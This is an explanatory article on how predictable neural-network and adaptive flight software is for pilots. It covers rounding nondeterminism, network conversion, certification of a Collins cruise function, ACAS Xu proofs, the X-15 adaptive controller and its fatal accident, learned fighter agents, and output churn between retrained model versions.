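Frozen weights and identical inputs don't guarantee identical outputs, because of the way computers round numbers. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to −100,000,000 just gives −100,000,000 again. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

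- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

Each node in a network adds up many products. A program on a single core adds them in the same order and rounds the same way every time. On parallel hardware, several units may each compute part of the sum. If the hardware combines the parts in whatever order the units finish, the order can vary between runs, and rounding can then change the answer.

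Cima and colleagues describe a practice that could have a similar effect. Software for graphics processors often contains many versions of the same calculation, tries them out at run time and keeps the fastest. After a restart, it might choose a different version, and that version might add numbers in a different order.

Designers can prevent both problems. They can choose the version when they build the software, although this ties the software to one hardware configuration, and they can make the parallel units combine their results in a fixed order. They can also convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space provided.

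The example above is extreme. In a typical network, the discrepancy would appear around the seventh digit and would change the advice only if two options had nearly identical scores. Few pilots would ever notice. Engineers might notice sooner, because some aircraft systems run the same calculation on two computers and shut one down if the results differ. If the comparison required an exact match, a harmless rounding difference could shut down a healthy computer.

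### From the training computer to the flight computer

The network that pilots use is a converted copy of the one engineers trained. Engineers train networks with large general-purpose software such as TensorFlow, which had more than 9,500 C++ source files by April 2021, according to Cima and colleagues. The engineers then export the network to a neutral format and rebuild it for the flight computer.

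During the conversion, engineers remove anything used only for training. Dropout, a common training method, switches off nodes at random so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. If an engineer accidentally left dropout active, the network's outputs would vary randomly even though its weights were frozen. Other errors are harder to spot. An operation with the same name may treat the edges of an image differently in the two environments, or a default setting may mean something different.

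Engineers may also change the network deliberately to make it smaller or faster. Quantization replaces the weights with whole numbers on a coarser scale. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each is stored in 8 bits, which allow 256 values, the step between neighbouring values is 2/255, or about 0.00784. A weight of 0.5 is 63.75 steps, which rounds to 64, so the flight computer effectively uses 0.50196. In the headwind function, with the bias unchanged, this would move the changeover from 40 knots to about 39.8. Pruning, which removes connections that contribute little, can change a network more, because engineers usually train it further afterwards to recover lost accuracy.

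Cima and colleagues say the converted network should ideally give the same output as the original for every input. They acknowledge that rounding makes this hard to achieve, and that engineers may not know exactly what the training computer calculated. Agogino and colleagues ask engineers only to confirm that the converted network still performs as required on the test data and still copes with new and slightly disturbed inputs. A network could pass these checks and still give different outputs from the original for some inputs.

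The flight computer is still deterministic despite these differences, because it only has to give the same output each time it receives the same input. But the differences matter if the manufacturer's evidence comes from the training version. An engineer who recorded where the original network's advice changes would be describing a slightly different function from the one on the aircraft. The obvious remedy is to repeat the important tests on the flight computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can't verify that the two versions match by examining hardware and software items one by one, and have to check after putting them together.

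### When memory changes by accident

Radiation can change a frozen network's weights because they are stored as electrical states in a memory chip. In single precision, flipping the least significant bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.50000006, which hardly matters. Flipping the most significant bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would overwhelm everything else in the neuron's weighted sum.

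Conventional software has the same weakness. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. It briefly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that a large number of A320-family aircraft, about 6,000 according to press reports, could be affected.

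EASA's emergency directive named a malfunction of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll, as a possible contributing factor. EASA ordered operators to replace or modify the affected computers before further flight. On most aircraft, airlines did this by returning to the previous software version.

The ELAC software contained no machine learning and did not change itself in flight. The authorities had approved it for one of the most critical jobs on the aircraft. If Airbus's explanation is right, it could still produce a movement no pilot would have expected. The choice of remedy also implies that the earlier version handled corrupted data better, and therefore that an approved update had made the aircraft more vulnerable in a way no pilot could have seen.

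The defences against radiation are the same for networks as for other software. Designers can use memory that corrects its own errors, check regularly that the stored values still add up to a known total, and compare the outputs of separate computers. But a larger network takes up more memory that radiation can corrupt. In single precision, an ACAS Xu network's 13,000 weights occupy about 52 kilobytes, while 100 million parameters occupy about 400 megabytes.

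### The Collins cruise function

Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function avoids most of these difficulties. Its network replaces a conventional algorithm, so it is presumably much easier to test: engineers can run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any combination of inputs. They cannot test a runway-recognition network this way, because no conventional program reliably recognizes runways.

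Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the goal was "to test the certification path itself" and that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements.

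They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The FAA uses issue papers to settle novel questions for particular projects. This one sets out an agreed way for Collins to show the network's compliance under several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. It is not a general approval of neural networks.

The function's level D classification also made agreement easier. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes level D software as a "black box". Engineers test that it meets its requirements, but under DO-178C they have to show very little about how it works inside and nothing about unintended functions. The standard requires no structural coverage at this level, so it doesn't matter that coverage is meaningless for a network. At level C, Collins would have had to find a substitute.

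Ford summed up the company's approach as "Same input, same output every time", and presented this as a result of freezing the model. Freezing alone doesn't guarantee it, but for a compact network on a conventional processor, the other conditions are fairly easy to meet. He also said that pilots don't care whether a function uses a neural network, only that it works and alerts them if it fails. Pilots may not care how the function is built, but a pilot planning a flight may also care which altitude it is about to recommend, and a failure alert doesn't provide that information.

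### What a mathematical proof can add

Since testing can't cover every input, engineers would like to prove properties of a network. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard example for such proofs. The original system looked up the best manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

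In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. Each hidden node outputs zero if its sum is negative and otherwise passes the sum on unchanged, so it is in one of two states. Once the states of all 300 hidden nodes are known, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a node into its two cases only when it has to.

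One statement they checked is that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when an intruder is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying fast towards the aircraft. They proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated limits, whereas even a million tests could have missed a failure between the tested points.

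They also used Reluplex to find a failure. If the two aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left", the network they examined should have output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but for at least one input it output neither.

Like a test result, such a proof applies only to the weights and the property that engineers checked. This one covers 300 feet of distance and rules out one wrong answer, but it does not establish whether the network will choose a left or right turn. Proofs also often ignore rounding, so the real flight computer might choose differently if the best option is ahead by a very small margin. Engineers can allow for this by proving that the margin is always larger than the possible rounding error.

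Cofer suggests that proofs of this kind, or extremely dense testing, could justify using small networks up to level A if they have only a few well-defined numerical inputs. He excludes networks that process images, partly because nobody can specify exactly which combinations of pixels show a runway.

Proofs may be the most useful evidence discussed so far for writing a manual. A pilot can understand and remember a statement such as "The system never reports clear of conflict when an aircraft is approaching head-on at this range." An average accuracy figure is much less help in anticipating what the system will do.

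### Fixed and deterministic, or fundamentally non-deterministic

The FAA's phrase "fixed and deterministic algorithms" fits a finished network whose designer has controlled the order of the arithmetic. EUROCAE's phrase "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" fits training better. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Each network is deterministic once finished, but nobody could have predicted which one a run would produce.

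EUROCAE may also have been thinking of the way engineers describe results, such as saying that a network finds the runway in 99.5% of test images. This sounds like a description of chance, but the network will either find the runway in a particular image every time or miss it every time. The percentage reflects the engineers' uncertainty about which images the aircraft will meet.

For camera images, the distinction makes little practical difference to the pilot, who has the same problem as with the headwind function. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart on a steady approach differ in thousands of pixels because of sensor noise and vibration. The network might recognize the runway in the first and miss it in the second, although the runway looks the same to the pilot.

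## Flight tests of controllers that changed during or between flights

Aviation guidance excludes learning in service because regulators approve one configuration at a time, but research pilots have flown with self-adjusting controllers since the late 1950s. The US Air Force tried such controllers on F-94 and F-101 aircraft before using one on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aeroplane. The engineers wanted the aircraft to respond to the pilot in the same way everywhere it flew. Because an aircraft's response can vary from minute to minute under a fixed controller, the controller may have to change constantly to keep that response the same.

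### How the X-15's controller kept the response constant

A B-52 carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15's flights lasted about 12 minutes on average and could exceed 350,000 feet. Tail surfaces work by deflecting air, so a movement that would pitch the aircraft sharply on the way down had almost no effect in the thin air at the top.

The X-15's controllers moved the tail to oppose unwanted rotation. The gain sets how far the tail moves for a given rate of rotation. With a gain of 0.2, for example, a rotation of 5 degrees per second produces 1 degree of tail movement. Two of the three X-15s had conventional systems with fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted its own gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked.

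The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, and a simple model determined how quickly the aircraft should reach it. In pitch, the model had a time constant of half a second, so if the pilot asked for 10 degrees per second, the aircraft should have been rotating at about 6.3 degrees per second after half a second and 8.6 after a second. The MH-96 measured the actual rate, multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the actual rate by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly. Meanwhile, its gain changer raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size.

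In thin air the gain could go higher before the oscillation began. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that the gain should vary inversely with the effectiveness of the controls. If thinner air halves the tail's effectiveness and the gain doubles, the aircraft responds as it did before.

The MH-96 changed one gain in each of pitch, roll and yaw, and did so within seconds. This is a much more limited change than a network adjusting thousands of weights over months of service. Frozen software can also produce a fairly constant response by taking its gains from a fixed table as flight conditions change. Unlike the MH-96, this method requires designers to know the aircraft's aerodynamics well beforehand, and the aircraft to have reliable measurements of the air around it.

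### What the pilots noticed

X-15-3 made 65 flights with the MH-96, the first in December 1961. NASA concluded that the system gave a nearly constant response in essentially all conditions where aerodynamic surfaces controlled the aircraft.

The pilots hardly noticed the changes in gain. Thompson and Welsh explain that a pilot decides what the aircraft should do and moves the stick until the aircraft responds as intended, usually without thinking about how far the stick has gone. In most phases of flight, pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain systems. It did better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where it damped out oscillations before the air thickened and the forces on the aircraft rose. In the 1971 report, an X-15 pilot calls it "vastly superior" in those two phases.

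Pilots did notice the loss of familiar cues. Lowering the landing gear on an ordinary aeroplane disturbs its balance, and the pilot can feel from this that the gear has moved. The MH-96 cancelled the disturbance. An ordinary aeroplane also tends to drop its nose as it slows, so the pilot pulls back on the stick to hold it up during the landing. X-15-3 held its nose where it was, and its pilots had to push the stick forward after levelling off for the landing. This felt so unnatural that they began setting some nose-down trim beforehand so that they could pull instead.

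According to Thompson and Welsh, such an aircraft feels "completely solid" until the pilot loses control. They attribute most of these effects to rate command, which made the stick set a rate of rotation, and not to the changing gain. A frozen controller with rate command would have removed the same cues.

The system also hid faults and modifications from pilots. Eight electronic components failed during the programme without any pilot noticing, and maintenance technicians found them later. A half-inch coating of experimental heat-resistant material on one side of the horizontal tail had no effect on the handling. A pilot could therefore anticipate the response to the next stick movement very well, but had less information about how much control remained in reserve.

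Thompson and Welsh report that pilots distrusted adaptive systems at first and sometimes felt that the system was flying the aircraft. They came to appreciate the better damping and the automatic modes, but some then had a bad experience and learned to distrust the system again.

### The loss of X-15-3

The gain changer worked by detecting a small oscillation at a particular frequency, but turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements could also produce signals at that frequency. When they did, the gain fell even though the controls were far from instability. Large commands could cause the opposite error by saturating the electronics and masking the small oscillation, so the gain kept rising past the point of instability.

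Excessive gain was especially dangerous on the X-15 because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move at only about 26 degrees per second. If pitch commands used all of that speed, none was left for roll. On two flights described in the 1971 report, X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason. One of these episodes began with a modest pitch command combined with some roll.

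On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams began a flight planned to reach 250,000 feet. About a minute after launch, an electrical disturbance, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, began to affect the aircraft's systems. Thompson and Welsh report that it repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains too low and slowed their recovery. The aircraft drifted in heading, reached 266,000 feet pointing 15 degrees to the right of its path, and continued to turn until it was descending sideways. It entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was in an inverted dive and the MH-96 began a sustained oscillation that prevented him from recovering in pitch. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

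The aircraft therefore had too little gain early in the flight, and by the end it had lost effective damping because the control system was saturated and oscillating. Adams could not have foreseen either problem from how the stick felt on earlier flights. Engineers might have foreseen the oscillation with describing-function analysis, a method from the early twentieth century for predicting when a control system will oscillate. NASA (2015), summarizing a later review, explains that this method accounted for the oscillation. Jeb Orr of Draper Laboratory, who worked on the review, said that designers relying only on simulation might have missed this case.

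Factors other than adaptation contributed to the accident. The review identified one primary contributing factor as a critical flight instrument that had been modified for a science objective and did not show which mode it was in. Adams was also receiving conflicting information from failing avionics, and ground controllers did not tell him about anomalies because they assumed that he understood the situation better than they did. The three X-15s had different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concludes that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures all affected the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) notes that this was the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.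 Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so this is weak evidence of how dangerous they are.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later examined whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they built a computer model of the X-15 and the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and went into a spinning dive. They concluded that adjusting the gains was not enough to cope with such a large change in the aircraft. When they repeated the simulation with a modern controller that adjusts many more parameters and allows for the limits of tail movement, the aircraft completed the manoeuvre.

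Dydek and colleagues also claim that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with their controller, which goes well beyond their evidence. They assumed the 80% figure rather than measuring it, and although it reproduced much of the accident, their model could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They reconstructed the sequence of events from a transcript of radio conversations. A mathematical guarantee of stability also depends on the aircraft and its faults resembling the model, and it wouldn't have corrected a misleading instrument. They claim less in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they ask how the controller and the aircraft together "might have led" to the crash.

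### A neural network that learned in flight

In the X-15 simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even when engineers made the aircraft so unstable that nobody could fly it unaided. This suggested that an adaptive controller might also help a pilot to land a damaged aeroplane.

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network stored measurements of how the aircraft responded and used them to alter the gains of the flight controls. In 2006 NASA let the network learn in real time while the flight control system simulated failures.

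Slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer, show how the weights changed. The controller compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model of how it should move. The learning rule kept adding corrections to the weights as long as the difference, or error, was outside a "dead zone". If the dead zone were 1 degree per second, for example, an error of 0.8 degrees per second would not change the weights, but an error of 3 degrees per second would. The rule also capped the size of each weight, which limited how far the network could alter the aircraft's behaviour. Within that cap, the weights could go on changing whenever hard manoeuvring produced errors outside the dead zone.

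The researchers simulated two kinds of failure. One changed how strongly the NF-15B's canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. The computers use that response to keep the aircraft stable in pitch, and the change made it less stable. The other failure froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the usual pitching effect and also made the aircraft roll.

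Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft in turns at three times the force of gravity, with the network on and off. They rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A pilot reaches a rating by answering questions in order:

| Question after attempting the task | If the answer is no |
| --- | --- |
| Is the aircraft controllable? | 10 |
| Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? | 7 to 9 |
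| Is the handling satisfactory without improvement? | 4 to 6 |

If every answer is yes, the rating is between 1 and 3. A rating describes one aircraft doing one task. It measures performance and effort, not whether the pilot could predict how the aircraft would respond. Unpredictable handling would probably get a poor rating because it makes precise flying harder, but a pilot can also learn to fly an aircraft that handles badly and still rate it poorly.

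The project's Congressional milestone was to improve handling by one level with a simulated failure. A level corresponds roughly to one of the bands in the table, so an improvement from 5 to 3 would count. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that with the frozen stabilator, pitch response generally improved when the network was on, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive late or are too large, so each one creates the need for another in the opposite direction.

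With the canard failure, adaptation improved the stability margins, which measure how far a control system is from uncontrolled oscillation. But the roll problem shows that an aircraft can follow its reference model better in one axis while becoming harder for a pilot to fly in another.

Like the MH-96, the network restored the aircraft to a response the pilot already knew. But the MH-96 normally adjusted to gradual changes in the air, while the network had to recover from a sudden failure. The pilot had to keep flying as the response changed, first when the surface froze and again as the network learned.

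### When the pilot and the controller both adapt

A pilot whose aircraft responds sluggishly will move the stick further. If the controller is correcting the same fault, the combined correction can be too large. Suppose 1 centimetre of stick normally produces 10 degrees per second of roll, and a failure halves this to 5. The pilot learns to move the stick 2 centimetres and gets 10 again. Doubling the controller's gain would also have been enough on its own, but if both happen, 2 centimetres produces 20. The pilot then cuts back, perhaps too far, and if the controller treats the new motion as another error, it changes the gain again.

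NASA looked for such interactions in flights with a modified F/A-18 around 2010 and 2011. The aircraft's non-adaptive controller used a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate which control movements would produce the response the pilot wanted, a method called dynamic inversion. Miller reports in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* that the aircraft handled well with this controller in all the tested conditions, apart from some noteworthy deficiencies.

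The researchers added a very basic adaptive controller to this baseline, then made it more complex step by step. Like the network on the NF-15B, the adaptive part compared the aircraft with a reference model and adjusted parameters to reduce the difference. Two pilots compared three adaptive versions with the baseline in abrupt manoeuvres and precise flying tasks, again using Cooper–Harper ratings. The simulated failures included a frozen left stabilator and a fault that made roll commands also pitch the aircraft.

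Testing the versions side by side made it possible to assess whether the extra complexity was worthwhile. A simple adaptive controller has an advantage for the pilot because it can change the aircraft's behaviour in fewer ways. But tests with two pilots can only show that a bad interaction exists, not that it is rare. These pilots were also flying planned failures in a programme designed to look for trouble, whereas an airline crew would meet the failure without warning and might not know that the controller was adapting.

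In NASA's AirSTAR programme, which used a small-scale model of a transport aircraft, pilots' ratings also showed the greatest overall benefit from adaptive control when stability and control were degraded. All the other control laws tested, including non-adaptive ones, were still much better than connecting the pilot's commands directly to the control surfaces, so some of the benefit came from having a good controller, whether or not it adapted.

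NASA chose a more limited form of adaptation for its large rocket, the Space Launch System. An adaptive part added to the rocket's fixed-gain controller increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 that flew more than 100 trajectories resembling the rocket's. NASA describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical measures of stability. Here "predictable" means predictable to engineers, since no pilot steers the rocket during launch.

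### New agents within hours on the X-62A

Learned agents raise a different problem because they choose the manoeuvres. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, machine-learned agents flew the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and test autonomy software. Hatch and Kozaitis write in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that the aircraft can develop and test capabilities "in real-time using machine learning". Accounts of the tests describe engineers changing the software between flights, although the phrase "in real-time" could suggest that the agents learned in flight.

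Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force could improve an agent after a flight, reload it and fly again within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory said that engineers switched between two research programmes' algorithms on board in minutes, and that pilots sometimes completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other. According to *USAF Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024), a Lockheed Martin release published by ASDNews, the teams made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights in less than a year.

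That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, but lines of code are a poor guide to how much an agent's behaviour has changed. An agent might fly every engagement differently after a change to the one line that sets its minimum distance from another aircraft, yet behave the same after a thousand lines are reorganized. Retraining can also replace all of an agent's weights without changing the program that runs them.

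The test teams relied on protections around the agent, because nobody could have put each of these versions through civil certification in a few hours. Lockheed Martin says the aircraft's established hardware and software architecture gives new agents a controlled environment. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently. For the 2023 dogfights against a crewed F-16, the teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones in which the aircraft flew nose to nose. A later campaign, HAVE HEAT, also used safety constraints on third-party software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in that campaign, after no more than three months of development.

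In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports the Air Force's statement that the safety pilots never had to use the disengagement switch during these dogfights. This is an impressive safety result, but it doesn't show whether the pilots could foresee what the agent would do. A safety pilot has to recognize when a manoeuvre is becoming dangerous, and can accept a completely unexpected turn if it leaves enough room.

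If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited to see what the agent did at that distance would have had almost no time to intervene. The pilots must have relied heavily on agreed limits for the engagement, which stay useful when the agent changes, while a pilot's sense of the agent's habits may not.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

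Saab and the German company Helsing had a learned agent, Centaur, fly a current fighter, the Gripen E, on three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025, under a contract from the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration. Centaur handled combat beyond visual range, in which pilots manoeuvre against opponents they detect with sensors. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, citing Helsing's website, says that Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning.

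The third flight pitted Centaur against a real Gripen D. Aerospace Testing International's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E fighter jet* reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off command-and-control data, to see how Centaur coped. The team could also have tested whether a pilot could anticipate Centaur, by asking the pilot before each engagement which way it would turn and comparing the answers with what happened.

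Saab planned to analyse the flight data, continue training Centaur and fly it again. Janes reports that the company wants to develop software in days and weeks rather than the usual months and years. Saab says that the Gripen E can be updated quickly without compromising safety, and that it flew Centaur without being restricted to experimental aircraft or limited test ranges. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and three flights are too few to show how well the process works over a long series of updates. As on the X-62A, a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

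According to Saab's announcement, published as ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and then cued the pilot to fire. The Gripen pilot therefore had to judge whether the advice made sense, and watching for danger was not enough. That role is closer to that of an airline pilot who receives a cruise recommendation, although much more is at stake. If Centaur's next version gives the cue earlier or at a different range, the aircraft may handle exactly as before, and the pilot will find out about the change only when the cue appears.

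## How much a retrained model changes its individual outputs

Average results would not show whether Centaur's next version gives its cues at different moments, because two versions of a model can be right equally often and still disagree about many individual cases.

### Why two training runs disagree

Suppose the training data for the headwind function contain no flights with headwinds between 38 and 43 knots. Staying level was best on every flight with a headwind below 38 knots, and descending was best on every flight with a headwind above 43. A function that switches from staying level to descending at 39 knots fits all these examples, and so does one that switches at 42.

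The function the manufacturer gets can depend on chance, because training usually starts from random weights. If the initial weights put the changeover at 20 knots, the algorithm raises it until the errors disappear, just above 38 knots. If they put it at 60 knots, the algorithm lowers it until it is just below 43 knots. Both resulting functions make no errors on the training data, but they give opposite advice at 40 knots.

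The order of the examples also matters, because each correction starts from the weights the earlier ones produced. New data can also move the changeover. If the new data included a flight at 41 knots on which descent was best, the changeover could no longer be above 41 knots.

A large network has many more gaps like this, because no dataset includes every combination of aircraft weight, temperature and wind. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called such training underspecified, meaning that the data and tests don't determine a single model. The same year, Marx and colleagues used the term predictive multiplicity for the result, in which several models with almost equal accuracy make conflicting predictions for the same case.

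A manufacturer can make a training run repeatable on the same data by recording the random choices and reusing them. But manufacturers usually retrain because they have new data, which can produce a different model even from the same starting weights.

### Ten thousand decisions

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions of a model give different outputs. Some of those differences are improvements. A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of all tested inputs that are negative flips. In 2019, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a related measure, the backward-compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

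Suppose that two versions of a function each make the same 10,000 decisions between left and right, and that each is correct 95% of the time. Each version makes 500 errors, but the number of disagreements depends on where those errors fall:

| Errors of the two versions | Disagreements | Negative flips | Compatibility score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the same 500 cases | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent of each other | 950 | 475 | 95% |
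| On entirely different cases | 1,000 | 500 | 94.7% |

If the errors are independent, the new version gets 5% of the old version's 9,500 correct cases wrong, which is 475. It also corrects 95% of the old version's 500 errors, which is another 475. Both versions are wrong on the remaining 25 errors, and they give the same answer because there are only two options.

A test report would show 95% accuracy in every row. Two unrelated versions with this accuracy would reach a compatibility score of 95% by chance, so that score is also less impressive than it sounds. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports a relative rate, which divides the number of negative flips by the number that independent errors would produce. This rate is zero in the top row, 100% in the middle row and about 105% in the bottom row.

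Engineers understandably worry most about negative flips. But a pilot trying to anticipate the output has to cope with all 950 disagreements, because someone who had learned to expect an error can also be surprised when it is corrected.

### Measured rates

Image classifiers can show churn even when they are retrained on the same data. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that networks trained repeatedly on three standard image collections disagreed substantially from run to run. Churn was higher among images that the networks misclassified, but it also affected images that they classified correctly.

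Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much a retrained model's predictions change when the training data change too. They trained small networks to sort chemical compounds into two classes, using nine datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training examples. For each dataset, they trained ten networks on random resamples, any two of which shared about 40% of the examples, and compared all 45 pairs. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but classified 8.0 to 21.8% of the test compounds differently.

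On one of these datasets, BACE, the networks were 77.9% accurate and disagreed on 16.1% of the compounds. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 34%, so they shared many of their errors. Because there were two possible answers, one network was right and the other wrong whenever they disagreed. Replacing one network with another would therefore cause negative flips on about 8% of the compounds on average.

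More training data reduced churn only slightly. When Prastalo and Jablonka increased the BACE training set from 200 compounds to 968, churn fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, though not steadily.

Churn also differed greatly between classes. In a dataset where 30% of the compounds belonged to the rarer class, churn was 25.1% for that class and 8.2% for the other. A warning system should stay silent most of the time, so the situations that call for a warning are its rarer class. If the same pattern held there, the system's outputs could change often in those situations even though overall churn was low.

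Ricci and colleagues studied another common kind of update, in which the new version recognizes more categories. They trained a network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained a new network on all 1,000. On the original categories, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.2% of the test images were negative flips.

When the new version also used a larger type of network, its error rate on the original categories fell to 22.3%. It corrected errors on about 9.4% of the images but introduced new ones, or negative flips, on 6.1%. The net gain of about 3 points doesn't show either figure. The new version's compatibility score works out at about 92%.

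Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, follow the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives examples from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming in which a version with a higher overall score gets something wrong that its predecessor got right. The researchers looked for warning signs that take little computation, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's output between versions, but found none that works in every setting. Engineers who want to know which answers an update has made wrong may have no good substitute for checking the answers.

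### Retraining for compatibility

Engineers can try to keep the new version close to the old one, most simply by penalizing new errors. Before retraining, they run the old version on the training examples and note which ones it gets right. They then give those examples more weight in the loss function, so that a new error increases the loss more than a repeated one. This method can act only on the training examples, and a large network may get nearly all of those right anyway.

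Ricci and colleagues included a simple method of this kind, which Yan and colleagues had used as a baseline in 2021. On ImageNet it reduced negative flips from 9.2% to 7.2% and raised the error rate over all categories from 32.9% to 33.2%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of smaller images, it did not reduce negative flips and raised the error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

Xie and colleagues first required the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit, then relaxed that requirement into a penalty in the training loss (*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, 2026). The penalty discourages negative flips but doesn't guarantee that the finished network stays below the limit, so engineers would still have to count the flips.

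Another method, distillation, trains the new version to imitate the old one. The loss combines the error against the correct answers with the distance between the two versions' scores. In the headwind function, the old version gives a score of +0.5 at 41 knots. If the target in the new data is −0.5 and both parts of the loss have equal weight, training pulls the score towards zero. Imitating the old version everywhere would also preserve its mistakes, so engineers can give imitation more weight where the old version was right.

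Ricci and colleagues propose combining distillation with a way to protect the old categories' margins. The margin is how far the correct category's score exceeds the highest score among the other categories. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores, so the network has to learn larger margins for the old categories. These larger margins remain when the engineers remove the bonus from the finished network. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new categories, they also train the network to imitate a second network that has learned all the categories in the ordinary way.

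These are the results on ImageNet when the old and new versions used the same type of network:

| Method of retraining | Negative flips | Error, old categories | Error, all categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 28.4% | 32.9% |
| Penalizing new errors | 7.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| Imitating the old version | 8.1% | 27.7% | 32.7% |
| Imitating eight new networks and the old one | 7.6% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
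| Protecting margins, with imitation | 6.1% | 24.7% | 32.8% |

Compared with ordinary retraining, the margin method reduced negative flips by a third without lowering overall accuracy. It was about 0.6 percentage points less accurate than imitating nine networks. A variant that measured the distance between scores differently raised the overall error to 34.1%. Even with the margin method, the new version got wrong about 8% of the images that the old version had got right.

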